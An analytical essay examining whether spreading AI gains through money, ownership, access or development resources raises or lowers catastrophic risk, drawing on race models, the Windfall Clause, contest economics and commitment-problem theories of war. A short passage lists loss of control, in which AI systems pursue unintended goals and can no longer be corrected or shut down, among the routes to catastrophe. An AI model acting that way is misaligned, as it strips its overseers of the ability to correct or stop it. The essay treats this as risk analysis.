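# Does broad sharing of AI gains reduce or raise catastrophic risk?

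## What can be shared, with whom, and which catastrophes are at stake

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring enormous wealth and power to the companies that develop it and to the countries that host them, chiefly the United States and China. Many people want those gains spread more widely, usually for reasons of fairness and economic development. Some propose cash payments or public shareholdings for citizens. Others propose giving poorer countries aid, cheap access to AI systems or help in building their own AI industries. Sharing would also change the risk of a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, permanent tyranny or human extinction, but it is far from obvious whether that risk would rise or fall.

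Whether broad sharing of AI gains reduces or raises catastrophic risk depends on what is shared, who receives it and which catastrophe one is worried about. A country that is behind in AI has less reason to rush out a barely tested system if it can count on a good share of the wealth whoever wins. But if its share arrives as chips and technical know-how, it may now be close enough to the leaders to enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) makes both points, which are compatible because the country receives different things in the two cases.

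### Money, ownership, access and the means to build

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI to people who would not receive them through the market alone. Price cuts made to beat a competitor do not count, even though they benefit customers, because they are ordinary commerce.

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dennis and colleagues sort the options for sharing by stage of production: what goes into an AI system, the system itself, and the profits it generates.

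Sharing development resources means sharing the computing power, data, skilled people, and knowledge needed to train a model. These inputs depend heavily on one another. Advanced chips are of limited use to a country without engineers to run them, and training data is of limited use without the chips.

Shared access lets more people or countries use AI systems that others have built. They might use an app, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model, or a downloaded copy of the model. A government can subsidise access or finance its export, and a company can charge less in poorer countries.

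Sharing money means passing on profits or tax revenue, as cash, services or dividends. Governments could do this through larger aid budgets, and companies through something like the Windfall Clause, a developer's advance promise to give away a set share of any extremely large profits.

The GovAI scheme also classes shares in AI companies as money, alongside cash transfers. For questions of risk, ownership should be a separate category, because a share, unlike cash, can carry a vote and ties the holder's wealth to the company's value. A new safety rule that halved the value of AI companies would make their shareholders poorer but need not affect someone who receives a flat yearly grant.

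These categories overlap. Recipients can spend cash on chips. The GovAI scheme counts a downloaded model as access, but a recipient who can retrain it also has part of what is needed to build the next model.

Who receives the gains matters as much as what is shared. Citizens mostly spend what they receive or use it at work, and very few could build an AI system with it. They matter here because they vote and because a small minority might do harm. Some firms, such as a hospital chain that rents a model, are just customers, but a start-up given free computing power and good training recipes may become a competitor of the leading developers. States can sign treaties, direct a national AI industry and go to war, so they have the most to offer in return and are the most dangerous recipients to strengthen.

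Most writing on benefit sharing concerns poorer countries. Sharing with a rival great power is harder, but it happens. Dennis and colleagues give the example of space surveillance data, which the United States shares with other governments, including China, to prevent satellite collisions. Sharing this data is easy to justify because a collision is bad for everyone, but sharing most AI resources is harder to justify.

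### When a benefit is also power

A leading country could offer another country aid or a veto over the release of the next AI model. Aid leaves their relative strength about the same, while a veto changes it. Power sharing means giving others a say over how AI is built and used, or the strength to resist those who control it. In practice, two questions usually settle whether an offer shares power: can the giver take it back, and can the recipient use it for purposes the giver opposes?

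A free chatbot looks like the easiest case for sharing. It is useful to students and shopkeepers, and the company can monitor its use and withdraw it at any time. If anything, the provider gains power. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around foreign AI may end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier pulls out, and that suppliers can use this dependence to extract concessions, much as oil exporters do. A stronger model would change the assessment, because access to a system that could do a defence ministry's weapons research would give users power even if they only rented it by the month.

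Exported chips sit on the recipient country's territory, so its government can seize them and train whatever it likes on them. If the country also has engineers, data and electricity, the chips give its government power fairly directly. Otherwise, they mainly provide income for whoever rents out the data centre. Leasing the same chips over the internet leaves more control with their owner, who can adjust or withdraw the service at any time.

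Open weights are the trained parameters of a model, which anyone can download, run and modify. No developer can recall them once they are released. Open weights share benefits, since a clinic can run the model for the price of the electricity and hardware. They also share power, since a government can run the model even after its supplier's government has imposed sanctions. But power sharing also includes a say in how AI is developed, which people who download the weights do not get. The developer still decides alone whether to train a successor and whether to release it.

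A voting share, by contrast, gives its holder a say in the company and a dividend, but no independent power, because the vote counts only while courts enforce company law and the company obeys. The holder's influence also depends on the size of the stake. A public fund with a third of the votes can help to remove a board, while a citizen with one share can attend the annual meeting but has almost no influence over the company.

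A cash dividend of a few hundred dollars a year is close to a pure benefit. A dividend that is large, permanent and legally hard to stop begins to look like power, because the recipient can spend the money on anything, including AI resources. A state that drew several per cent of its national income from such a fund could use it to buy chips or missiles. If the payer can stop the payments at will, they instead give the payer power over everyone who depends on them.

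The same transfer can shift power or not, depending on its size, whether it is reversible and what the recipient already has. This complicates using sharing to make AI safer, because a rival state that gives up its own AI programme will want something in return that nobody can take away later, and irreversible transfers are the ones that shift power.

Sharing only the harmless things also has a drawback. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect AI benefit sharing on its present course to strengthen the two leading powers further, because poorer countries will have to pick a supplier and accept its terms. They cite global health, where poorer countries have handed over genetic resources under international agreements but have usually failed to get the pandemic products that researchers elsewhere made with them. The parallel is loose because AI services differ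 from vaccines, but it suggests that benefits tend to arrive late or not at all when the recipients lack bargaining power.

### Four routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or disabling a country's power and water systems.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Wiaterek and Snoeij mention this danger in connection with an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

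AI could lead to war between states even if no AI system malfunctions. A country that sees its rival about to gain a permanent military advantage might bomb the rival's data centres while it still can. Or a missile defence designed with AI might persuade one nuclear power that it could survive a war with another.

In a seizure of power, a small group, such as a company's leadership, an army faction or a sitting government, uses AI to take and keep control of a country or the world. Past dictators needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to more or less cooperate. A regime with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of them.

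Measures against one route to catastrophe can make another more likely. Keeping the most capable model in a single well-guarded laboratory protects very effectively against misuse by outsiders, but it could also help someone who controls the laboratory seize power. Much of the disagreement about sharing arises because people have different routes in mind.

Dennis and colleagues name two ways in which benefit sharing can raise risk, misuse and competition. Competition does so through race pressure, the incentive to cut safety in order to develop or deploy AI before a rival. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer has a 70% chance of finishing first if it skips a last round of testing, and a 50% chance if it does the testing. The tests would cut the chance that its system causes a disaster from 10% to 5%. If finishing second is worth nothing to the developer, it will consider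 only its chance of finishing first without causing a disaster, which is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, without the tests and 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, with them. It therefore skips the tests. Its rival makes the same calculation and skips them too, so neither gains on the other and both systems are twice as likely to cause a disaster. Neither developer is reckless by its own standards, but neither counts the harm to bystanders. The result depends on how bad it is to come second, which shared money can change, and on how close the rival is (the capability gap), which shared technology can change.

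### What spreads without anyone's help

Sharing can change the risk, for better or worse, only if it goes beyond what markets would do anyway, and markets already share the use of AI widely. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. About one in twelve of them pays, counting business subscriptions, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Advertising helps fund the free version. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or roughly a dollar per weekly user, so paying customers and investors presumably cover much of the cost of free use.

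Prices are harder to establish. Dennis and colleagues estimate that in early 2025, a month of moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. They also found that the price per unit of text was falling quickly. More recently, *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026), from the Serbian news site Naslovi.net, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches the company's leading model at a fifth of the price. Because both models are on sale at the same time, the comparison shows how cheap near-frontier AI has become relative to the best, but is little evidence of how fast prices have fallen.

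Free models widen access further. By the time of the GovAI report, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Dennis and colleagues use facts like these to raise an objection to their own subject, which is that benefit sharing may be redundant. Hardly anyone needs to build a model from scratch to benefit from one, so if most people can use good AI cheaply and also gain from faster economic growth, a programme to spread the benefits adds little.

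The usage figures support this only in part. Microsoft (2026), in its *AI Diffusion Report* for the first quarter, estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used AI, against 15.4% in the Global South. For the second quarter, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *微软报告* (2026), gives Microsoft's figures as 28.8% and 16.2%, with a world average of 18.8%. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio stayed at about 1.8 because use grew at a similar rate in both groups. Some of the obstacles are unrelated to the price of AI. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report*, with data from 2025, estimated that nearly four billion people lack basics such as electricity and an internet connection.

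Low prices may not last. Dennis and colleagues suspect that some developers were charging less than they could to win users, and point out that further price cuts may depend on the market staying competitive.

The market spreads access far better than it spreads the other three things. Someone in Nairobi who uses a free chatbot every day gains no claim on the company's profits. By default, most of those profits go to people in the few countries that dominate the industry. The United States and China also hold far more computing power than any other country. Governments deliberately limit some sharing too, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips.

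For catastrophic risk, the redundancy objection is strong where a model is already free to anyone with a phone, because subsidizing it for another million farmers creates hardly any new danger of misuse and hardly any new safety. The objection is weak for race pressure between great powers, which markets do little to relieve. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded users in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their chatbots, so the American companies' ordinary commerce offered least to the governments with the strongest reasons to fear an American lead in AI.

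Beyond that baseline, these are the main arguments about what sharing would do.

| Effect on risk | Argument | Kind of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers | Losing a race hurts less if the winner shares the prize, so developers cut fewer corners | Money, ownership |
| Lowers | Countries will accept safety rules in exchange for benefits | Money, access |
| Lowers | People who gain from AI will support the rules that govern it | Money, ownership |
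| Lowers | Citizens with secure incomes and votes are harder to dominate | Money, ownership |
| Lowers | Defensive tools in many hands blunt cyberattacks and epidemics | Access |
| Lowers | Several capable developers can keep any one of them in check | Development resources |
| Raises | More people can turn a capable system to mass harm | Access |
| Raises | More developers, closer together, race harder | Development resources |
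| Raises | People who live on AI profits will oppose limits on AI | Money, ownership |
| Raises | Recipients who depend on a provider cannot resist it | Money, access |
| Raises | Countries may speed up risky programmes so that others will pay them to stop | Money, access |

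## Does sharing the prize slow a race?

If developers cut safety because losing a race would be much worse than winning it, then those who expect a share of the winner's prize will cut safety less, because losing would be less bad for them. This argument doesn't show how large the share has to be, or whether developers are racing for money.

The size of the share matters, even in a simple example. The developer described earlier skipped its last round of tests because they would have cut its chance of finishing first from 70% to 50%, and second place was worth nothing. Suppose now that its rival runs the tests, and that second place is worth something as long as nobody causes a disaster. Testing becomes the better choice only once second place is worth about 82% as much as first, which means a split of roughly 55 to 45. Even if the winner handed over 30% of the prize, the developer would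 still do better to skip the tests.

That developer can only test or not test. Most formal models let developers choose safety by degrees, and smaller shares then have some effect.

### How a desperate runner-up makes the leader careless

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. The winner gets 1 if it works, but a failure is a disaster in which everybody gets 0.

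A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity, where enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. (Teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success are possible too, but Armstrong and colleagues leave them out.)

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The runner-up can still win, but only by choosing a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is enmity. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is larger than the enmity.

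With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. The runner-up's aversion to losing limits how careful the leader can be, so anything that makes defeat easier to bear lets the leader take more care.

The size of the effect depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams whose capabilities could each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply that cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average risk of disaster from 67% to 42% if everyone's capability is public, but only from 67% to 56% if each team knows just its own. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, the same cut lowers the risk from 50% to zero. The public case is probably the closest to the present race, because companies that sell their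 models reveal much about their capabilities, although their unreleased work is less visible.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Sharing technology could also narrow the gap between the teams, which by itself raises the risk in their model. They don't list sharing money, but it is easy to add because the prize is left undefined in the model.

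### Promising the winnings away

The best-known scheme for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2019), mainly as a remedy for unemployment and inequality. They mention competition only in passing, saying that payments across borders might make countries compete less bitterly for the gains from AI.

A longer report under the same title, by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), sketches a payment schedule. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If its profits equaled 2% of world output, more than any company they could find had ever earned, it would give away about a tenth of them.

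Signing early looks cheap because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and put the expected cost of the promise at $649 million in present value. For comparison, the most generous corporate donor gave $414 million in cash in 2015. A leading developer would presumably rate its chances higher now, and the expected cost rises in proportion, to about $6.5 billion at a 10% chance.

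*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the promise to the Armstrong model, with the winner giving a share τ of the prize to good causes. Firms may dislike those causes to a degree *w*, measured on the same scale as enmity. At 0, a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1, it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. The promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*). The donated part is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so the firm gains less by winning.

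The earlier race had an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they mildly dislike (*w* = 0.2), the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so enmity falls to 0.44. The leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 55%. The same formulas give these results for other pledges.

| Share of prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
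|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 68% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 55% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 0.20 | 0% | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Both firms gain from every pledge in the table. A leader who promises half gives up a good part of the winnings but is nearly twice as likely to have winnings at all. The schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would reduce the risk less than a pledge of half. A company with profits of 2% of world output would be in the 10% row, where the risk hardly changes. Even a company with profits of half of world output would give away only about 44% of them. A clause meant to slow a race would have to require firms to share much more than one meant to fund retraining and aid.

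Firms don't always gain by joining. When capabilities are public, Bova and colleagues show that some pledge benefits everyone if *w* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without the clause. In the example that limit is 0.8, so the firms could dislike the causes a great deal and still want to sign. But a leader so far ahead that it already takes full precautions would give up money without making the race safer. If firms have to decide before they know who is ahead, the limit rises with how dangerous they expect the race to be. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, they would gain by pledging the entire prize if *w* is below about 0.4.

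The choice of causes therefore matters nearly as much as the amount. If firms considered the donation as bad as a disaster, even a large pledge would not affect safety. A Chinese developer might well feel that way about a fund run from Washington, as might an American developer about one run from Beijing.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. This keeps firms from waiting for others to sign first, since nobody owes anything until everyone has signed. It also lets a single holdout, possibly a foreign state's laboratory, cancel the whole arrangement, which may be a serious drawback. If only the leader in the example pledges half the prize, the same algebra gives a disaster risk of 60%, not much worse than the 55% when both pledge. If only the runner-up pledges, the risk is still 74%. The likely winner's pledge matters most because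 it makes losing easier for everyone else, and requiring unanimity can prevent it from taking effect. On the other hand, according to the 2020 report, a signatory must stay competitive with firms that have not signed, and a company that gives away half its profits has less to reinvest. All of these results also assume that the winner pays, which is doubtful if winning gives it the power to refuse.

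### Other models of the prize

Armstrong's race happens in a single step. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a longer race, in which three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so in a faster race the laboratories know less about safety when they reach each new danger. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three. Each laboratory is sure of part of the industry's value as long as it survives, and the rest is a prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early.

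Gan assumes that the prize is half of the industry's total value and that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the prize shrinks to a quarter of the total, the laboratories cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it grows to three quarters, the chance rises to 81%. Gan ran these cases to test the model's sensitivity, but three laboratories would create the same smaller prize by pooling half of the winnings and splitting them equally.

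Even if the prize is shared, laboratories still have a reason to rush, because each bears only a third of the industry's losses from the danger it adds and ignores the rest. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12% if speed brought no advantage in winning the prize, but to 6% under a binding rule on everyone's research. The remaining problem is relatively larger when the technology is less dangerous. With a 25% risk at full speed, removing the reward for speed closes 69% of the gap between racing and the binding rule, compared with 91% in the more dangerous case.

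Shared ownership could deal with both causes. Gan's equations imply that if each of the three laboratories owned an equal part of all three, they would behave as the common rule requires, because each would count its rivals' losses as well as its own. A cash pool doesn't have that effect. Competition authorities would probably object to shared ownership, since it also gives rivals a reason to raise prices.

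By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not change the reward for arriving early, so the companies have as much reason to hurry as before. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, with no penalties and no limit on speed. The audits may still make each step safer.

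Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic result. Two rivals each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. If an AGI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it. Each rival would therefore suffer the same harm whether it went first or second, so the prospect of a worse disaster gives neither more reason to wait.

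Sharing does make them wait. If the follower receives a share *S* of the prize, the advantage of going first shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2*S* and disappears at an equal split. Tan also derives the smallest share that would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two of them together:

*S*\* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*)

Here *p* is the chance that the AGI is safe, *D* is each side's loss from a disaster and *I* is the cost of deploying. If the chance of disaster is 20% and the loss is ten times the cost of deploying, the follower needs 40% of the prize. If the loss is a hundred times that cost, the follower needs 49%. For disasters on the scale of extinction, the split must therefore be nearly equal, and no leading company or government has offered anything like that.

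Tan's claim that fear of disaster never restrains a race depends on assuming that the rival will deploy regardless, so that waiting protects nobody. In other models, restraint reduces the danger, and fear of disaster can slow the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause out of self-interest if they consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with losing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed from moment to moment, and also finds that greater danger favours going slowly. Firms that are level with each other pause while AI is not too far ahead of safety research, and race once it is too far ahead.

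Tan and Roussel agree about the prize itself. When Roussel and colleagues reduce the winner's advantage, a mutual pause becomes stable even if a catastrophe would do less harm. For some pairs of states, though, the smaller prize only turns a race that neither would leave, even if the other did, into one that each would leave if it trusted the other to do the same.

These models all assume that developers trade safety for speed because finishing first brings a larger reward, so it follows naturally that shrinking that reward helps. Because they share this assumption, their agreement should not be counted as several independent confirmations. Testing whether people behave that way requires experiments.

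### Contests with real money

Economists have studied the gap between first and second prize since at least Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper on promotions. In their model, two workers compete for the higher of two wages, which goes to whoever produces more. Output depends on both effort and luck. Each worker tries harder until the burden of a little more effort equals the increase in the chance of winning times the difference between the wages. Raising both wages by the same amount doesn't change effort. If the burden grows with the square of effort, halving the difference halves the effort.

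The theory predicts real people's behavior reasonably well. In 1987, Clive Bull, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt tested it by having pairs of students choose costly numbers that stood for effort, to which the experimenters added a random amount. Average choices settled near the predicted level, though individuals varied a lot. In a 1990 study of professional golf, Ronald Ehrenberg and Michael Bognanno estimated that an extra $100,000 in prize money lowered players' scores by about one stroke over four rounds. Tournaments pay fixed percentages of the purse, so a larger purse also widens the gaps between places.

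Playing better golf doesn't involve cutting corners, so a contest that allows harmful behavior is a closer comparison. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports repeated laboratory contests in which participants could exert effort and also sabotage one another. Both effort and sabotage increased with the gap in pay. Sabotaging a rival is very different from risking a shared catastrophe, because the saboteur expects to win and avoid harm. But the result supports the general idea that a large gap encourages harmful ways of winning as well as useful ones. Sharing the prize would therefore probably reduce effort on useful work too.

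A game that Domingos and Han designed is closer still to an AI race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes two companies that advance one step a round if they play safe and one and a half if they don't. The one in front at the end wins a prize of 100. Playing unsafe raises the risk that the winner loses everything, but the loser faces no such risk and keeps what it has earned along the way. Coming second therefore protects a company in the game, though it wouldn't in a real AI catastrophe. A version in which disaster hits both companies and the runner-up's prize varies would test the argument far more directly.

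In theory, adding a second prize can intensify a race. Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela showed in 2001 that when extra effort becomes steeply harder, several prizes can draw more total effort than a single large one, because weaker contestants then have a chance of winning something. A payment to whoever comes second in AI would reward a country or company for staying in the race, or even for joining it, whereas a payment that people receive whether or not they build AI would not. The Windfall Clause is better designed in this respect than a deal to split the profits among the leading developers, although developers may care less about money that goes to strangers.

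### Wealth, rank and security

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is divisible and that any part of it is as good as any other. This assumption is reasonable for an investor. It is less accurate for a developer who fears that a rival would be careless with a powerful system or use it badly, because receiving a share of the gains does not make the rival more trustworthy. It may be quite wrong for a government. If half of what the winner gains is military or political power that nobody will give away, pledging half the money shares only a quarter of the prize. In the example above, the chance of disaster then falls to 68% instead of 55%.

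Scholars of international politics have argued for decades about how much governments care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. In 1988, Joseph Grieco expressed this concern as a formula in which a state values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner gains more. If a deal gives the leader 60 and the laggard 40, and *k* is 2, the laggard values it at 40 − 2 × 20, which is zero. The laggard may as well refuse, even though the deal would make it richer.

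Evening out the gains removes the laggard's objection but creates one for the leader. If the formula also works in the leader's favour, the leader values the original deal at 60 + 2 × 20, or 100. If it hands over 10 so that each side has 50, its valuation falls by half, to 50, and the laggard's rises by 50. Together, two states like this can gain from sharing only if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would hit them both.

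Two later papers, both from 1991, suggest limits to this pessimistic argument. Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. When there are many, falling slightly behind one partner matters less if the deal puts a state ahead of all the others. This offers some reassurance to middle-sized countries but very little to the United States and China. Robert Powell argued that governments worry about a rival's gains when the rival could turn them into a military threat. If war is too destructive to be useful, governments worry less about relative gains and follow ordinary self-interest. On Powell's account, a fearful state would value a dividend more if it came with some assurance against attack. AI could revive the worry about rivals' gains by providing a defence that seemed to make war survivable.

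Enough wealth would satisfy some of a government's wants, such as good hospitals, secure pensions or cheap energy, and its rival can have the same things at the same time. Other wants are positional, such as being the world's leading power, meaning that one side can have more only if another has less. Security can be of either kind. If defence is easier than attack, two countries can both be safe from invasion, but if attack is easier, each can feel safe only by being stronger than the other.

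Official statements suggest that governments have both kinds of want. The United States government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is a plainly positional goal. In the same month China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Wider access would address that concern. Neither statement is strong evidence of what the governments would accept in private. Countries have good reason to praise leadership when they are ahead and sharing when they are behind, so the two governments might well make the opposite arguments if their positions were reversed.

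Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, has a more hopeful reply. He argues that AI could make the total gains so large that a secure share would give each side nearly everything it wants. A side that tried to take everything would then gain little more and risk a lot. He calls the goal "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, because nearly everyone would be much better off by their own standards.

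To illustrate the reply with invented numbers, suppose two countries each have one unit of wealth and value every tenfold increase equally. If AI multiplies the total a thousandfold, an equal split gives each country 1,000 units, or three tenfold increases. Seizing everything would give one country 2,000 units, which is only about 3.3 tenfold increases. If a country that tries to seize everything and fails is left with the one unit it has today, it should try only if its chance of success is above 91%. If AI only doubled the total, a chance above 50% would be enough.

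This is a good reason to think that governments give up less by compromising as the total grows, provided they mainly have wants that wealth can satisfy. A government that cares only about its share would still try to take the whole total at anything better than even odds, however much AI multiplied it. A country with a thousand times its present wealth could also buy many more weapons. For a rival that fears attack, the growth that makes Drexler's bargain easier to accept also makes it more dangerous to trust, unless the bargain limits arms.

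## Can a promise to share be believed?

A pledge to share slows a race only as far as the competitors believe it. In the race from the last section, a pledge of half the prize cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 55%. If both firms think the winner is only 50% likely to keep the pledge, it has the same effect as a fully believed pledge of a quarter of the prize, and the chance of disaster is 68%. If they think the winner is only 20% likely to keep it, the chance of disaster is 73%, barely below the 75% with no pledge.

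Those promised a share of AI gains have good reason to doubt the promise, because it has to be kept just when the promiser has become much stronger than anyone who might enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

### Why the stronger side cannot bind itself

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the classic account of why such a promise may not be believed. War is destructive, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. They may still fail to agree if power is shifting between them. The rising state would promise moderation later in exchange for peace now, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court or police force can make it keep its word. The declining state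 can foresee this and may attack while it still has a chance.

Nobody in this story has to be malicious, or mistaken about the other side's aims. The declining state may not even expect an attack. What it fears, in Fearon's account, is the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. (He doesn't claim that this fear caused the war by itself, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk one.)

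Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift has to be. For two patient states that care only about how much they can expect to get, bargaining breaks down if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and *d* is the fraction of everything at stake that a war would destroy.

Suppose two countries would each have a 50% chance of winning a war today, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Fighting now is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the total, to each of them. Suppose also that advanced AI will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%. The leader could then get 72% by fighting, so it will settle for no less, and the laggard can expect at most 28%. The laggard does better to fight today, even though a permanent equal split would give each country 50%. The laggard would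 stay at peace if AI raised the leader's chance to less than 75%. At 70%, for example, the laggard could expect to keep 44%.

Sharing generously before the leader's AI is ready doesn't help much. Even if the leader handed over everything until then, a few good years would not make up for a permanent loss. If AI made the leader certain to win, the laggard could count only on the 20% that the leader saves by not fighting. If AI also let the leader conquer with few losses, that share would shrink towards zero.

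The formula is somewhat reassuring for nuclear powers. If two sides start with equal power, no shift in power makes war worthwhile when the war would destroy more than a third of what is at stake, as a nuclear war surely would. But a state that is behind has options that would lose it less, such as sabotaging the leader's data centres or speeding up its own programme. The formula fits these options only roughly, because they don't settle the dispute permanently, as war does in Powell's model. Still, the less a state would lose by acting, the smaller the shift in power that would justify it.

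*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough military superiority that the rest of the world could no longer constrain it. The country would then honour earlier treaties only as long as it chose to. According to the essay, rival countries would much prefer a guaranteed share of the new wealth to a nuclear war, but nobody can give them that guarantee.

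The essay suggests two remedies. One is lie detection good enough to test whether leaders mean to keep their treaties. This would help against plain deceit, but it would show only what a leader intends today and could not bind a successor. The other is to build AI that refuses to help its own government overpower other countries. This comes closer to solving the problem because it would remove the government's power to break the promise. The rival would still need a way to check that nobody could retrain the system later.

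Fearon points to an older solution, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. In past centuries, a European state that gained territory sometimes let the other powers gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. The giver then faces a commitment problem of its own. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

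Powell shows that states can keep making concessions without a war as long as each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that shifts it sharply can make fighting the better choice. By the same reasoning, an AI leader might be willing to hand over its older methods year by year, but not the weights of its best model all at once.

### Paying the laggard in technology

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a trade of this kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager marked the paper as preliminary and do not seem to have published a final version. Some results also come from numerical computation rather than proofs, so the details deserve less trust than the main idea.

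In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and one starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery could bring "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but nobody knows in advance which one will. The first state to reach it gains a lasting benefit, the other suffers a lasting loss, and neither makes any further decisions.

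Suppose the leader tries to buy the laggard out of the race. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing, since no court will make it stop. The leader knows this, so it doesn't pay.

Instalments solve that problem, because the leader can stop paying as soon as the laggard resumes research. But they make the leader's own promise doubtful. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard sits out, and eventually the laggard is so far behind that it wouldn't race even if the payments ended. The leader then has no reason to continue them, so it stops.

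Suppose the laggard has no real chance of catching up once it is five discoveries behind. At a gap of four, it sees that the payments and its last real chance to race are both about to end, so it races. The leader expects this and stops paying at four. That gives the laggard a reason to race at three, and so on back to the beginning, where neither side agrees to the deal.

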